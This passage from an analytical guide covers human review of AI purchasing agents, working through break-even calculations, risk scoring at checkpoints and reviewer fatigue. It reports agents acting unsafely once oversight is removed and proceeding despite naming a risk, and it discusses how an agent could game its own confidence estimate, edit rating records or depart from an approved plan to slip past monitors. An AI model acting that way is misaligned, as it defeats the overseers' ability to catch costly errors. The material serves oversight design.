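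- *L* is the loss the company avoids if the reviewer catches it
- *c* is the cost of the review, including delay

The left side is the average saving from one review.

### The controller order

If the agent gets 4 percent of its orders wrong, a reviewer catches 60 percent of those errors, and a review costs $120, only the larger of the two losses in the controller case justifies a review.

| Error | Average saving from a review | Decision |
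|---|---|---|
| Wrong model, returned for a $2,000 fee | 0.04 × 0.60 × $2,000 = $48 | No review |
| Mistaken agreement, cancelled late for $72,000 | 0.04 × 0.60 × $72,000 = $1,728 | Review |

The break-even loss is $120 ÷ (0.04 × 0.60) = $5,000, and the calculation does not use the order's $20,000 price. If the reviewer catches only 10 percent of errors instead of 60 percent, the break-even loss rises to $30,000.

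*L* is smaller if someone would notice the error in time anyway. With the daily check described earlier, a bad agreement costs the company an average of $10,440 instead of $72,000. Approval beforehand would then save about $251, still more than its $120 cost.

The rule's main benefit is concentrating reviews where they save the most. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders, of which 50 could lead to the $72,000 charge and 950 to the $2,000 fee.

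| Policy | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 orders | $120,000 | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Review only the 50 | $6,000 | $86,400 | $80,400 |

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses a similar total, which is the cost of decisions that go to a person plus a penalty for errors in the rest.

Both calculations treat each order separately, but a wrong stock figure can cause errors in later orders too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the harm from an unreviewed action as growing as the agent takes more actions without review. Under this model, if the initial harm is about a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The share depends on how fast the harm is assumed to spread, but the model gives a company a reason to check a sample of its small orders.

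### What a review costs

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the costs of delay, of interrupting someone and of the time that person takes to answer. In the controller case, an hour of a buyer's time might cost $80 and a day's delay would lose about $40 of the discount, for a total of about $120.

Delay can cost far more when stock is low. If waiting a day for approval would stop the production line, the review would cost $40,080, and the break-even loss would be about $1.7 million. The company should then arrange a faster review, because an urgent order can still contain an expensive error.

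A busy reviewer also delays everyone else's work. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of this delay, so the level of risk that justifies a review rises as the queue gets longer. If congestion doubled the cost of a review to $240, the break-even loss would double to $10,000.

Reviewers also refuse some good agreements. Suppose a reviewer wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, and each is worth $14,400. This costs an average of 0.96 × 0.05 × $14,400 = $691 per review, which brings the full cost of a review to $811. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) accounts for these false alarms and shows that review raises the share of correct decisions only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on the same cases. This reviewer would lower the share from 96 to 93.6 percent, but the review would still save about $917 on average because the errors it catches cost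 much more than the good agreements it loses.

### What a reviewer can catch

Of the four inputs, *d* is the easiest to assume a value for and then forget that it is an assumption. *READY or Not* (2026) repeats its analysis of when companies can safely deploy agents, assuming that human review succeeds 80, 85, 90, 95 or 100 percent of the time. More optimistic assumptions let the agents handle more cases alone, although the agents themselves had not changed.

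A company can measure *d* by planting known errors among the proposals awaiting approval, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 36 to 81 percent. The break-even loss could therefore be between about $3,700 and $8,300.

Ordinary reviews provide evidence too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording whether a reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed something that was right, or passed on an unclear case. Approval records alone can't show which errors the reviewer accepted, so the company has to add the errors it discovers later.

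When reviewers can't check every action, they should start with those where *p* × *d* × *L* ÷ *c* is highest, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose two orders could each lose $50,000. One has a 10 percent chance of error, but the reviewer would catch only a tenth of those errors, so a review saves $500 on average. The other has a 4 percent chance of error, and the reviewer would catch 60 percent of those errors, so a review saves $1,200 on average.

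*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing which AI-generated answers to review. Of the 720 answers, half were wrong and only 20 percent could be reviewed. Ranking the answers only by their chance of being wrong left 88.1 percent of the errors uncorrected. A ranking that also considered impact and how easily someone could fix the error left 71.6 percent uncorrected, although both rankings sent about the same number of wrong answers to review.

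Fixed rules decided which errors were correctable, so the test didn't measure how human reviewers perform. The second ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were harder to correct. A purchasing reviewer has an advantage, since they can refuse a suspicious order without knowing how to fix it.

### A correctly processed order can still be a bad deal

The 4 percent covers only processing errors, such as misreading the offer or ordering the wrong model. Even if *p* is zero, the agreement costs the company an average of $25,600 a year, because the $2.0 million exposure to supplier A's failure has an expected cost of $40,000 a year and the discount is only $14,400.

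A reviewer can catch this only by looking at the supplier shares, the stock and the replacement time. If a reviewer with that information has a 60 percent chance of recognising the problem, the review saves an average of 0.60 × $25,600 = $15,360 in the first year. Software could do the subtraction before the review, leaving the reviewer more time to question the 2 percent chance of failure and the 60 days needed to replace A.

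The company should hold the order for review, and the reviewer should refuse the offer as it stands. Another 50 days' stock would remove the assumed production loss and leave about $7,800 of the discount each year. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that demand falls and the company has to cancel, committing now would have an average value of

0.90 × $7,800 − 0.10 × $72,000 = −$180

even before counting the cost of unwanted stock. The reviewer could instead ask supplier A for free cancellation until demand is clear, and build up the stock while suppliers B and C are still delivering. If A agrees and a lawyer accepts the exclusivity term, the company could then take the discount.

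### Counting each loss once

The $2.0 million loss comes from two of the five factors. Operational criticality provides the $40,000 a day and the 10 days of stock, and supplier concentration provides the 60 days without another source. A company that enters $2.0 million under each factor and adds them counts the same stoppage twice and gets $4.0 million. At a 2 percent chance of failure, the expected loss becomes $80,000 a year instead of $40,000, so the company would refuse a $60,000 discount that more than covers the real expected loss.

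It can avoid this by listing events instead of factors and giving each event one loss.

| Event | Loss | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the wrong model | $2,000 | Return terms |
| The company cancels after 48 hours | $72,000 | Contract terms and reversibility |
| Supplier A fails | $2.0 million | Criticality and concentration |

The same problem can occur with small losses. If staff enter the same $2,000 return fee under financial exposure, contract terms and reversibility, the total is $6,000, and a review appears to save $144. The company would then spend $120 on a review that saves only $48.

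One event can still cause several losses. If supplier A fails, the company might lose production and owe penalties to its own customers. It should add those two amounts, provided the $40,000 a day doesn't already include the penalties. It should leave out the cancellation charge unless the contract requires payment even after A stops delivering.

### How Xu and colleagues score an agent's actions

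Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a similar rule to decide when a person should step in before an insured agent causes a loss. They start with a trace, which is a log of the steps an agent takes during one task, and score each step:

*r* = *α* × (*w*₁*β* + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*δ* + *w*₄*ε*)

Here *α* is irreversibility, *β* is blast radius on a scale from 0 to 1, *γ* is uncertainty, *δ* reflects the step's place in the task, and *ε* is how clearly one could tell from the log that the agent caused a loss. The weights *w* vary by field. For financial work, *ε* gets half the weight because an insurer needs proof before it pays. A purchasing company should give *ε* less weight, since it owes the $72,000 whether or not it can prove what the agent did.

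Irreversibility multiplies the other terms because Xu and colleagues assume that an action that changes nothing can't cause an insured loss. If the formula added irreversibility instead, a harmless search of 2,000 supplier records would get a high score for its blast radius. With multiplication, an irreversibility of zero makes the whole score zero. The default values are:

| Action | Irreversibility |
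|---|---|
| Read, search or test a query without running it | 0.00 |
| Write to a file with saved versions | 0.10 |
| Add a database record that can be rolled back | 0.20 |
| Send a request that has no further effect if repeated | 0.25 |
| Send a request that has a new effect each time | 0.55 |
| Write to a file without saved versions | 0.60 |
| Run a reversible system command | 0.65 |
| Delete something that can be restored | 0.70 |
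| Send an email or other external message | 0.80 |
| Complete a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Run a destructive system command | 0.95 |
| Delete something permanently | 1.00 |

The controller order could be classed as a request that has a new effect each time it is sent (0.55) or as a financial transaction (0.90). Neither default value changes when free cancellation ends. Xu and colleagues tell companies to replace the defaults when backups or approvals make an action easier to undo, so a purchasing company could use a low value during the 48 hours of free cancellation and a high one afterwards.

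In one worked example, an agent repairs a program and then changes a live database. Eight of its ten steps score zero, an edit scores 0.081, and the database change scores 0.621. The score for the whole task, *R*, is 60 percent of the average step plus 40 percent of the average of the worst fifth of steps. Xu and colleagues get about 0.29 and convert it into a chance of failure with

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(3 − 6*R*))

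which gives 22.1 percent. That is above their example's 15 percent threshold for an alert. But they use only the worst step, while a fifth of ten steps is two. Averaging the worst two lowers *R* to about 0.18 and the chance of failure to about 13 percent, so the alert would not go off.

Xu and colleagues' rule is to intervene when the expected reduction in insured loss is at least the extra cost of the review. This is the same as comparing *p* × *d* × *L* with *c*, except that *L* is the insurer's loss. If the policy had a $2,000 deductible, the insurer would pay nothing towards the $2,000 return fee, but the company would still have to pay it. The default review costs run from $20 for a customer whose agent only reads data to $220 for financial operations. Xu and colleagues base these on wages, overhead and review time, so a company also has to add the cost of delay. They assume how much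 loss a review prevents instead of measuring it with real reviewers.

### What the results show about purchasing

Xu and colleagues first tested their method on 25,000 simulated tasks. When they charged every customer the same price for insurance, the average pricing error was about $17,700. Using the customer's details and the trace reduced the error to $569. However, the simulator generated the traces from the same hidden chance of failure that it used to calculate the correct price. The test therefore shows that the method can recover information the simulator put into the traces, but it doesn't show that real traces contain that information.

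They also tested their rule, which chooses reviews by expected loss, on 1,000 traces from real runs of coding agents. Without intervention, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases (the conditional value at risk) was about $11,000. The rule cut this by 72 percent to $3,069 while sending 18.8 percent of tasks for review. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action did worse on both counts, intervening in 25.7 percent of tasks and reducing the loss to $5,018.

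These losses are estimates, not money that anyone actually lost. Fixed rules assigned a loss to each trace, and the same estimates determined when to intervene. The comparison shows which policy works better if the rules are right. Xu and colleagues varied the assumptions 500 times, which they describe as a sensitivity test, not proof that the losses are accurate.

The expert audit gives limited support for the rules. The expert left the suggested labels unchanged in 295 of 300 traces, but the labels were already filled in, and a filled-in answer is easier to accept than to replace. The expert rated the reason given for the loss as fully satisfactory in only 53.7 percent of cases and partly satisfactory in the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

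The method was only modestly successful at predicting which coding tasks would fail. On 5,000 traces, its AUC was 0.637, which means it gives a randomly chosen failed task a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The trace score alone reached only 0.548. Xu and colleagues describe the better result, 0.637, as the same kind of score with two fitted numbers. But those numbers only stretch and shift the score, which can reverse the ranking but can't otherwise change it, so the improvement must come from additional information or a different calculation.

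The study's strongest evidence for irreversibility comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Without irreversibility, the correlation between the method's ranking and the correct one fell from 0.948 to 0.751, where 1 is a perfect match. But the correct ranking came from the simulator's hidden chance of failure, and the simulator generated the irreversibility values by adding noise to that same chance, so removing them took away direct information about the correct ranking.

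The ablation also treats irreversibility as a sign that an action is likely to fail. In purchasing, irreversibility mainly affects how much an error costs. For example, a final payment to the right supplier is correct even though it is hard to undo. The reason to give irreversible actions more attention is their consequences, which this test didn't measure.

The coding traces also don't show the business consequences of an agent's actions, such as a supplier refusing a cancellation or a production line running out of parts. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) took the tasks in *SWE-smith* from 128 open-source software projects and introduced most of the bugs themselves. Agents try to fix the bugs in test environments. Their traces can show which tools an agent uses, in what order, and whether software can score the steps as they happen. Xu and colleagues gave only 41 of the 1,000 traces a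 financial customer profile.

A purchasing company could keep the intervention rule and replace the invented losses with its own records of return fees, cancellation charges and corrected orders. Those records would be better evidence about the controller order than another 1,000 coding traces.

### Rare errors

An agent that has made no mistakes may not have handled enough orders for one to appear. Its error rate can still be bounded with the rule of three, described in *Missing data as data*. If an event never occurs in *n* cases, a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 orders without an error, the agent's error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

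Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can overestimate their frequency, so a company should treat the result as an upper limit, not its best estimate.

The rule shows how much experience an agent needs before the company can stop reviewing its orders.

| Loss if wrong | Error rate at which review breaks even | Orders without an error needed |
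|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 10% | 30 |
| $72,000 | 0.28% | 1,080 |

An agent that orders supplies every day could reach 30 in about a month, but one that makes a single year-long agreement each month would need 90 years to reach 1,080. The orders also have to be similar, because 30 correct orders for printer paper are little evidence that an agent can read a minimum-purchase clause. They have to be independent too, and the count should restart when the company changes the agent's model.

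### Unknown chances of error

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had AI models judge whether agents built on the same models had completed 100 coding tasks.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
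| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted failure 23 percent of the time, but the agent failed 78 percent of the time, more than three times as often. Companies now have newer models, and purchasing may be easier to judge than coding, but an underestimate of this size would change the decision. If the 4 percent in the controller case were an agent's own estimate and the real rate were 12 percent, a review would save $144 on average, enough to justify it even for the $2,000 error.

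*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds overconfidence, but concludes that confidence scores can help rank cases. Before using the scores as probabilities, a company has to compare them with results, for instance by counting how many of the orders given 95 percent confidence were right. It should also check how well the scores rank cases, since Kaddour and colleagues found AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.58 when the models judged finished work. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced their overconfidence.

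The company often needs to know only whether *p* is above the break-even rate. For the $72,000 charge, that rate is 0.28 percent, so a manager who can't tell whether the agent errs 1 or 4 percent of the time can still decide to review.

### Losses without a price

Some losses can enter the formula only as an arbitrary dollar figure. Nagaraj and Lee argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that there is no defensible rate for converting an exposed customer record or a compliance breach into dollars. Any rate a company chooses is a value judgement that later users may mistake for a measurement.

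A company can instead work backwards from the break-even loss. Suppose an agent is about to send a supplier a file that may contain a competitor's confidential prices. With the same *p*, *d* and *c* as before, a review is worthwhile if the company would pay more than $5,000 to avoid the disclosure. A manager can usually judge whether it would without deciding if the harm amounts to $20,000 or $200,000. The company shouldn't set a price on harms that money can't repair, such as an injury caused by the wrong safety part.

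### When a fixed gate is safer

A gate applies however low the estimate of *p* is, so it is safer than the formula when one loss could ruin the company. Suppose an action has a 0.1 percent chance of error and could lose $150,000. A review with a 60 percent chance of catching the error saves an average of $90, so by the formula, a $120 review isn't worth its cost. A company with $50,000 in the bank should still pay for it, because the review removes 60 percent of the risk of insolvency for only $30 more per action than it saves on average.

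*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) notes that the benefits of automation build up gradually over many successes, while a serious failure is sudden and hard to reverse. An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors are spread out or happen together. A 4 percent rate could mean four scattered mistakes in every 100 agreements, or a faulty model update that makes every agreement wrong on one day in 25. Xu and colleagues prove that insuring more customers doesn't remove the risk of a loss that affects them all at once.

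Gates also suit actions for which the company has no records, because any value for *p* would be a guess. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends more scrutiny for actions an agent has not taken before. A gate is also safer if the agent, or a supplier whose emails it reads, could influence the estimate. An agent that reports 99.9 percent confidence can avoid a review that depends on a calculation, but a rule that stops every new minimum purchase above $25,000 would still apply.

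The gate can use the upper limit of an agent's estimated error rate instead of the average. Lonkar proposes this for critical fields, such as amounts and account numbers, so that good results in other fields can't offset errors in these. An agent with no errors in 100 payments would fail a gate set at 1 percent, because its upper limit is still 3 percent.

The calculation works better for frequent, affordable errors that leave records, such as wrong quantities and returned goods. A gate that required review in all of these cases would repeat the loss in the 1,000-order example, where reviewing the 950 smaller orders cost $68,400 more than it saved. The company can apply the gates first and use the calculation for everything that passes. The controller order would not pass, because its minimum purchase alone is enough to stop it.

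## Rating actions as they happen and the load on reviewers

A gate can stop the controller order only if software examines the order before supplier A receives it. The company therefore needs a checkpoint between the agent and every system the agent can act in. The checkpoint, not the agent, has the password for the supplier's website. It allows each action, holds it for a person to review, or refuses it.

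Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a checkpoint of this kind for personal assistants. It sorts each tool by what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something, and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls it. But it doesn't check the values in the call, so a $20 order and a $20,000 order get the same rating. A purchasing company has to check those values. The company should also send the agent's email through the checkpoint, because the agent could accept an offer in a message.

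### From a proposed order to a decision

When the agent submits the controller order, the checkpoint looks up each factor in the company's own records.

| Factor | Source of the data | Result for the controller order |
|---|---|---|
| Financial exposure | Purchasing system and spending records | $20,000 now, $240,000 over the year |
| Operational criticality | Continuity register, parts lists and storeroom count | $40,000 a day, after 10 days' stock runs out |
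| Supplier concentration | Spending by item and list of approved suppliers | A's share rises from 40% to 100%; 60 days to replace A |
| Contract terms | Contract store and the text of the offer | Minimum purchase and possible exclusivity |
| Reversibility | Cancellation terms and the time of the next human check | Free for 48 hours, then $72,000 |

The order meets the conditions for review, so the checkpoint holds it. The checkpoint would allow an ordinary reorder that had no minimum purchase and did not change the supplier shares. It would refuse a payment of any amount to an unapproved bank account.

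Approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. If supplier A raises the minimum to $300,000 while the order is waiting, the checkpoint has to detect the change and request approval again.

The last step is to log the decision. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the answer, the operation, the decision and any escalation. The company should also save the factor values and the version of the rules, even for actions that ran without review. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a bad order went out because a threshold was too high or because the stock count was wrong.

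### Missing data should raise the rating

Missing data on the other factors is dangerous too, just like a missing link in the dependency map. The checkpoint should treat a blank as the worst plausible value, not as zero. For example, if it can't find any cancellation terms, it should assume that the company can't cancel. Similarly, Yan's checkpoint asks the user when no rule applies, or when the classification fails or has low confidence.

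If a tenth of 2,000 daily actions lack a record and each review takes six minutes, this rule adds 20 hours of review work a day. Many of those actions will probably involve the same items, so completing each record once takes less time than reviewing every order. If the continuity register is briefly offline, the checkpoint could use yesterday's copy for routine reorders and hold only actions that might reduce the supply of a part.

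### Keeping the rating independent of the agent

An agent that rates its own action can repeat the mistake that led to the action. If it overlooked the minimum purchase when it chose the offer, it will probably omit the minimum from the rating too.

The AI developer Anthropic faced a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced "auto mode", in which a separate AI model decides whether riskier commands may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since they could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the model got worse at catching commands that went beyond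 the user's request. Without them, however, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

A purchasing checkpoint can avoid part of that burden by looking up the facts itself. But the agent must not be able to edit the records used for the rating. If it could mark a dormant supplier as active while tidying a list, the controllers would appear to have a second source.

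### Fixed rules and AI models

Fixed rules suit facts that are already numbers or dates, such as a supplier's share or a cancellation deadline. They give the same answer every time, and an auditor can check them. The rules work less well on text. Yan compared a keyword rule with an AI model on 120 tools that three people had labelled. The model matched the full set of labels for 72.5 percent of the tools, and the keyword rule for 43.3 percent. Without the 20 tools used to refine the model's instructions, its figure was 69 percent.

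The model was also inconsistent. When Yan had it label 10 difficult tools 10 times each, five received different action labels across runs. In a simulation where users had banned a category of action, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category. Sending low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11 percent, because most of the model's mistakes were high-confidence labels.

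Claude Code combines both methods. Fixed lists allow harmless actions, such as reading files. A fast model checks the rest, and a slower check runs only on the actions it flags.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

At 2,000 actions a day, these rates would mean about 170 false alarms with the fast check alone and eight with both. Adding the slower check saves reviewers a lot of work, but more than twice as many dangerous actions are missed. The miss rates are based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate for both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent, rather than the 17 percent measured. Anthropic says the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

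AWS allows a model's rating as an optional input if fixed rules recheck it. A company can apply this by letting the model raise a rating but never lower one. If the model flagged an odd promise in supplier A's email, it could then send the order to a person, but a misleading email couldn't cancel a hold that the minimum purchase had already triggered.

### Whether agents respond to a change in risk

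A company might need fewer checks if agents became more careful as the stakes rose. AURA-Eval, the test by Shang and colleagues described earlier, measures whether they do. It uses 157 records of agents at work in which a risk arose without anyone attacking the agent. The researchers cut off each record when the risk appeared or just before the agent acted, and asked a model for its next step. They then changed one of six properties at a time.

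| Dimension | What it measures | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | How harmful the direct result is | Scheduling error | Leaked passwords |
| Scale | How many people or things the action touches | One recipient | Every employee |
| Target susceptibility | How sensitive or defenceless the target is | Adult who knows technology | Child |
| System dependency | How much else relies on the target | Personal draft | Company-wide template |
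| Oversight | Whether anyone can stop the action first | Required confirmation | Automatic execution |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can restore the target | Recoverable file | Secret made public |

The edits could change only the user's request and the environment's responses, so the agent's earlier steps stayed word for word the same. Some edits made a risk harder to notice. Three AI models reviewed the 916 edits, and the researchers kept 650. They also wrote paired versions of many scenes, one in which the agent could do the task safely and one in which it couldn't. The final test had 1,249 items.

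The 20 models included five leading ones: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1. The table gives the range of unsafe actions in each group. "Open-weight" models are models anyone can download.

| Models | Task can be done safely | Task can't be done safely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 leading | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| 10 other open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |
| 5 tuned for safety | 13.0–17.9% | 36.1–77.1% |

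The models were much better at taking a safe route than at stopping when there wasn't one. They also did not become cautious enough as the risk rose. Shang and colleagues compared decisions before and after an edit for nine of the models. Increasing the scale turned 14 of 78 safe decisions unsafe. Removing oversight turned 45 of 86 unsafe (the 52.3 percent mentioned earlier), including two of 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight of nine for Qwen3 32B.

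An agent should be more careful without oversight, since nobody else can catch its mistakes. But some of these edits changed more than oversight. In one scene, a user wants to send customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers to a marketing agency. Eight of the nine models first held back. All nine sent the file once the user had authorised the transfer in advance, called the data "standard marketing contact info" and become unavailable. The models may have been responding to the clearer instruction as well as to the lack of review.

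When models acted unsafely after a change in scale or oversight, they usually hadn't identified the risk. But in 22 percent of these failures, they named the risk and went ahead anyway, so a company can't rely on an agent to stop after writing a warning.

The AI judges agreed with people on whether an action was safe in 78.6 percent of 84 cases. Newer models may behave differently, and the test covers only the next decision, not a whole job. Even so, given the oversight result, a company that stops reviewing an action because the agent handled it well under review should measure the agent's errors again after the change.

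### Acceptable steps with a bad result

Suppose the company tells its agent to cut the cost of buying controllers. The agent takes three steps over a month, and each seems reasonable on its own.

| Step | Why it seems acceptable | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cut stock from 10 days to 6 | Three suppliers can cover a late delivery | 3 suppliers, 6 days' stock |
| Let supplier C's agreement lapse | A and B remain | 2 suppliers, 6 days' stock |
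| Move B's orders to A | A is cheaper | 1 supplier, 6 days' stock |

If supplier A then failed, the line would stop for 54 days and lose $2.16 million. A gate for critical parts with one supplier would catch the third step, but by then C may have sold its capacity to someone else and the stock would already be low.

The company can catch the problem earlier by having the agent submit its plan. The checkpoint then rates each step and the position the company would be in after the last one. People also seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests for single actions, though they probably rejected some of those plans because they were unsuitable rather than dangerous.

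An agent may not follow its plan, even after the plan is approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. The checkpoint therefore has to compare each step with the approved plan and hold any step that departs from it.

The three steps could come from different plans or agents, so the company also needs the running totals described earlier, measured from the last stock level and supplier shares that a person approved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly measures drift against an explicit goal, plan or policy. It distinguishes drift from "contamination", in which an agent saves a wrong value and uses it again. A wrong replacement time in the supplier records would distort every later rating that uses it, so the company has to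 correct the record as well as the order.

### Ten hours of review a day

If agents propose 2,000 actions a day, the checkpoint holds 5 percent and each review takes six minutes, the work takes 10 hours:

2,000 × 0.05 × 6 = 600 minutes

One person working eight hours without a break can review 80 of the 100 actions held each day. The other 20 wait, and after five days the backlog is 100. To keep up, the reviewer would have to cut each review to 4.8 minutes, which might mean not reading the contract.

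When reviewers have too much to do, the company can add reviewers, hold fewer actions for review or slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests pausing low-priority agents at such times. Choosing a different agent can also change the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. At 2,000 actions a day and six minutes per review, that difference would be about 19 hours of review a day.

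### What reviewers approve and miss

Mitchell and colleagues trace concern about the reviewer's job to Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Recent studies find similar habits among people who supervise agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, while 20.6 percent said they approved some by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may overstate their care, so they could be less careful than they reported.

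Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, swapping one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

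Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also working on a study project, not their own code, so mistakes mattered little to them. A purchasing manager who has to explain a $72,000 charge might be more careful. But these testers missed a command that was meant to look dangerous, and a harmful clause in a supplier's offer is much harder to notice.

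Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, although less clearly. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. Approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation because reviewers also commented less.

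Reviewers can do a lot of checking and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied widely.

Asking people less often may not help either. In Yan's study, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

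| Method | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Write rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison is not fully random. Still, it shows that holding an action protects a company only if the reviewer is willing to refuse it. The checkpoint should block outright any term the company already knows it would never accept.

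None of these studies observed purchasing staff. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) adds that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. The exact percentages therefore may not apply to a purchasing department, but the risk that reviewers will approve actions out of habit is serious enough to plan for. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking one person's approvals when they come in long runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the rest.

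### What a review request should contain

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files or causing related problems. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A purchasing agent's request that reads "Create order, supplier A, $20,000" has the same fault, because it doesn't show what could make the order dangerous.

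| Part | Request for the controller order |
|---|---|
| Action | Buy all controllers from supplier A for a year, at least $240,000 |
| Factor that triggered the review | Supplier concentration: one supplier left for a part that can stop production |
| Evidence | The clause itself; 10 days' stock; 60 days to replace A |
| Alternatives | Keep all three suppliers; ask for longer free cancellation; build up stock first |
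| Deadline | Thursday, 5 p.m.; without an answer, keep ordering from all three |

The evidence should come from the original records. In one of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant believed an agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart that held only two.

A better layout may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. The same researchers designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The company should therefore test a new request form on sample requests with planted errors before it cuts the time allowed for each review.

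Reviewers should see the evidence before the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own.

Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse either a single action or the whole approach. If a reviewer can refuse only a single $20,000 order, the agent may return with an $18,000 order on the same terms. Claude Code stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The same rule would limit repeated attempts by a purchasing agent.

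AWS advises passing an unanswered request to someone else or using a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking works for supplier A's offer because the other suppliers are still delivering. It could be the wrong choice when the factory needs a seal tomorrow, so an urgent request should reach a second reviewer well before its deadline.

### Using decisions to correct the thresholds

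Suppose reviewers handle 2,000 held actions in a month of 20 working days. Grouping the results by trigger shows where their time is useful.

| Trigger | Held | Changed or refused | Review time per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New minimum purchase | 100 | 30 | 20 minutes |
| No criticality record | 900 | 9 | 10 hours |
| Price over 5% above the last order | 1,000 | 21 | 4.8 hours |

The company should keep the first rule and complete the records that the second relies on. It can use the log to test a change to the third. If 600 of the price increases were below 8 percent and reviewers corrected only two of them, raising the threshold to 8 percent would save 60 hours of review a month, but those two corrections would not be made.

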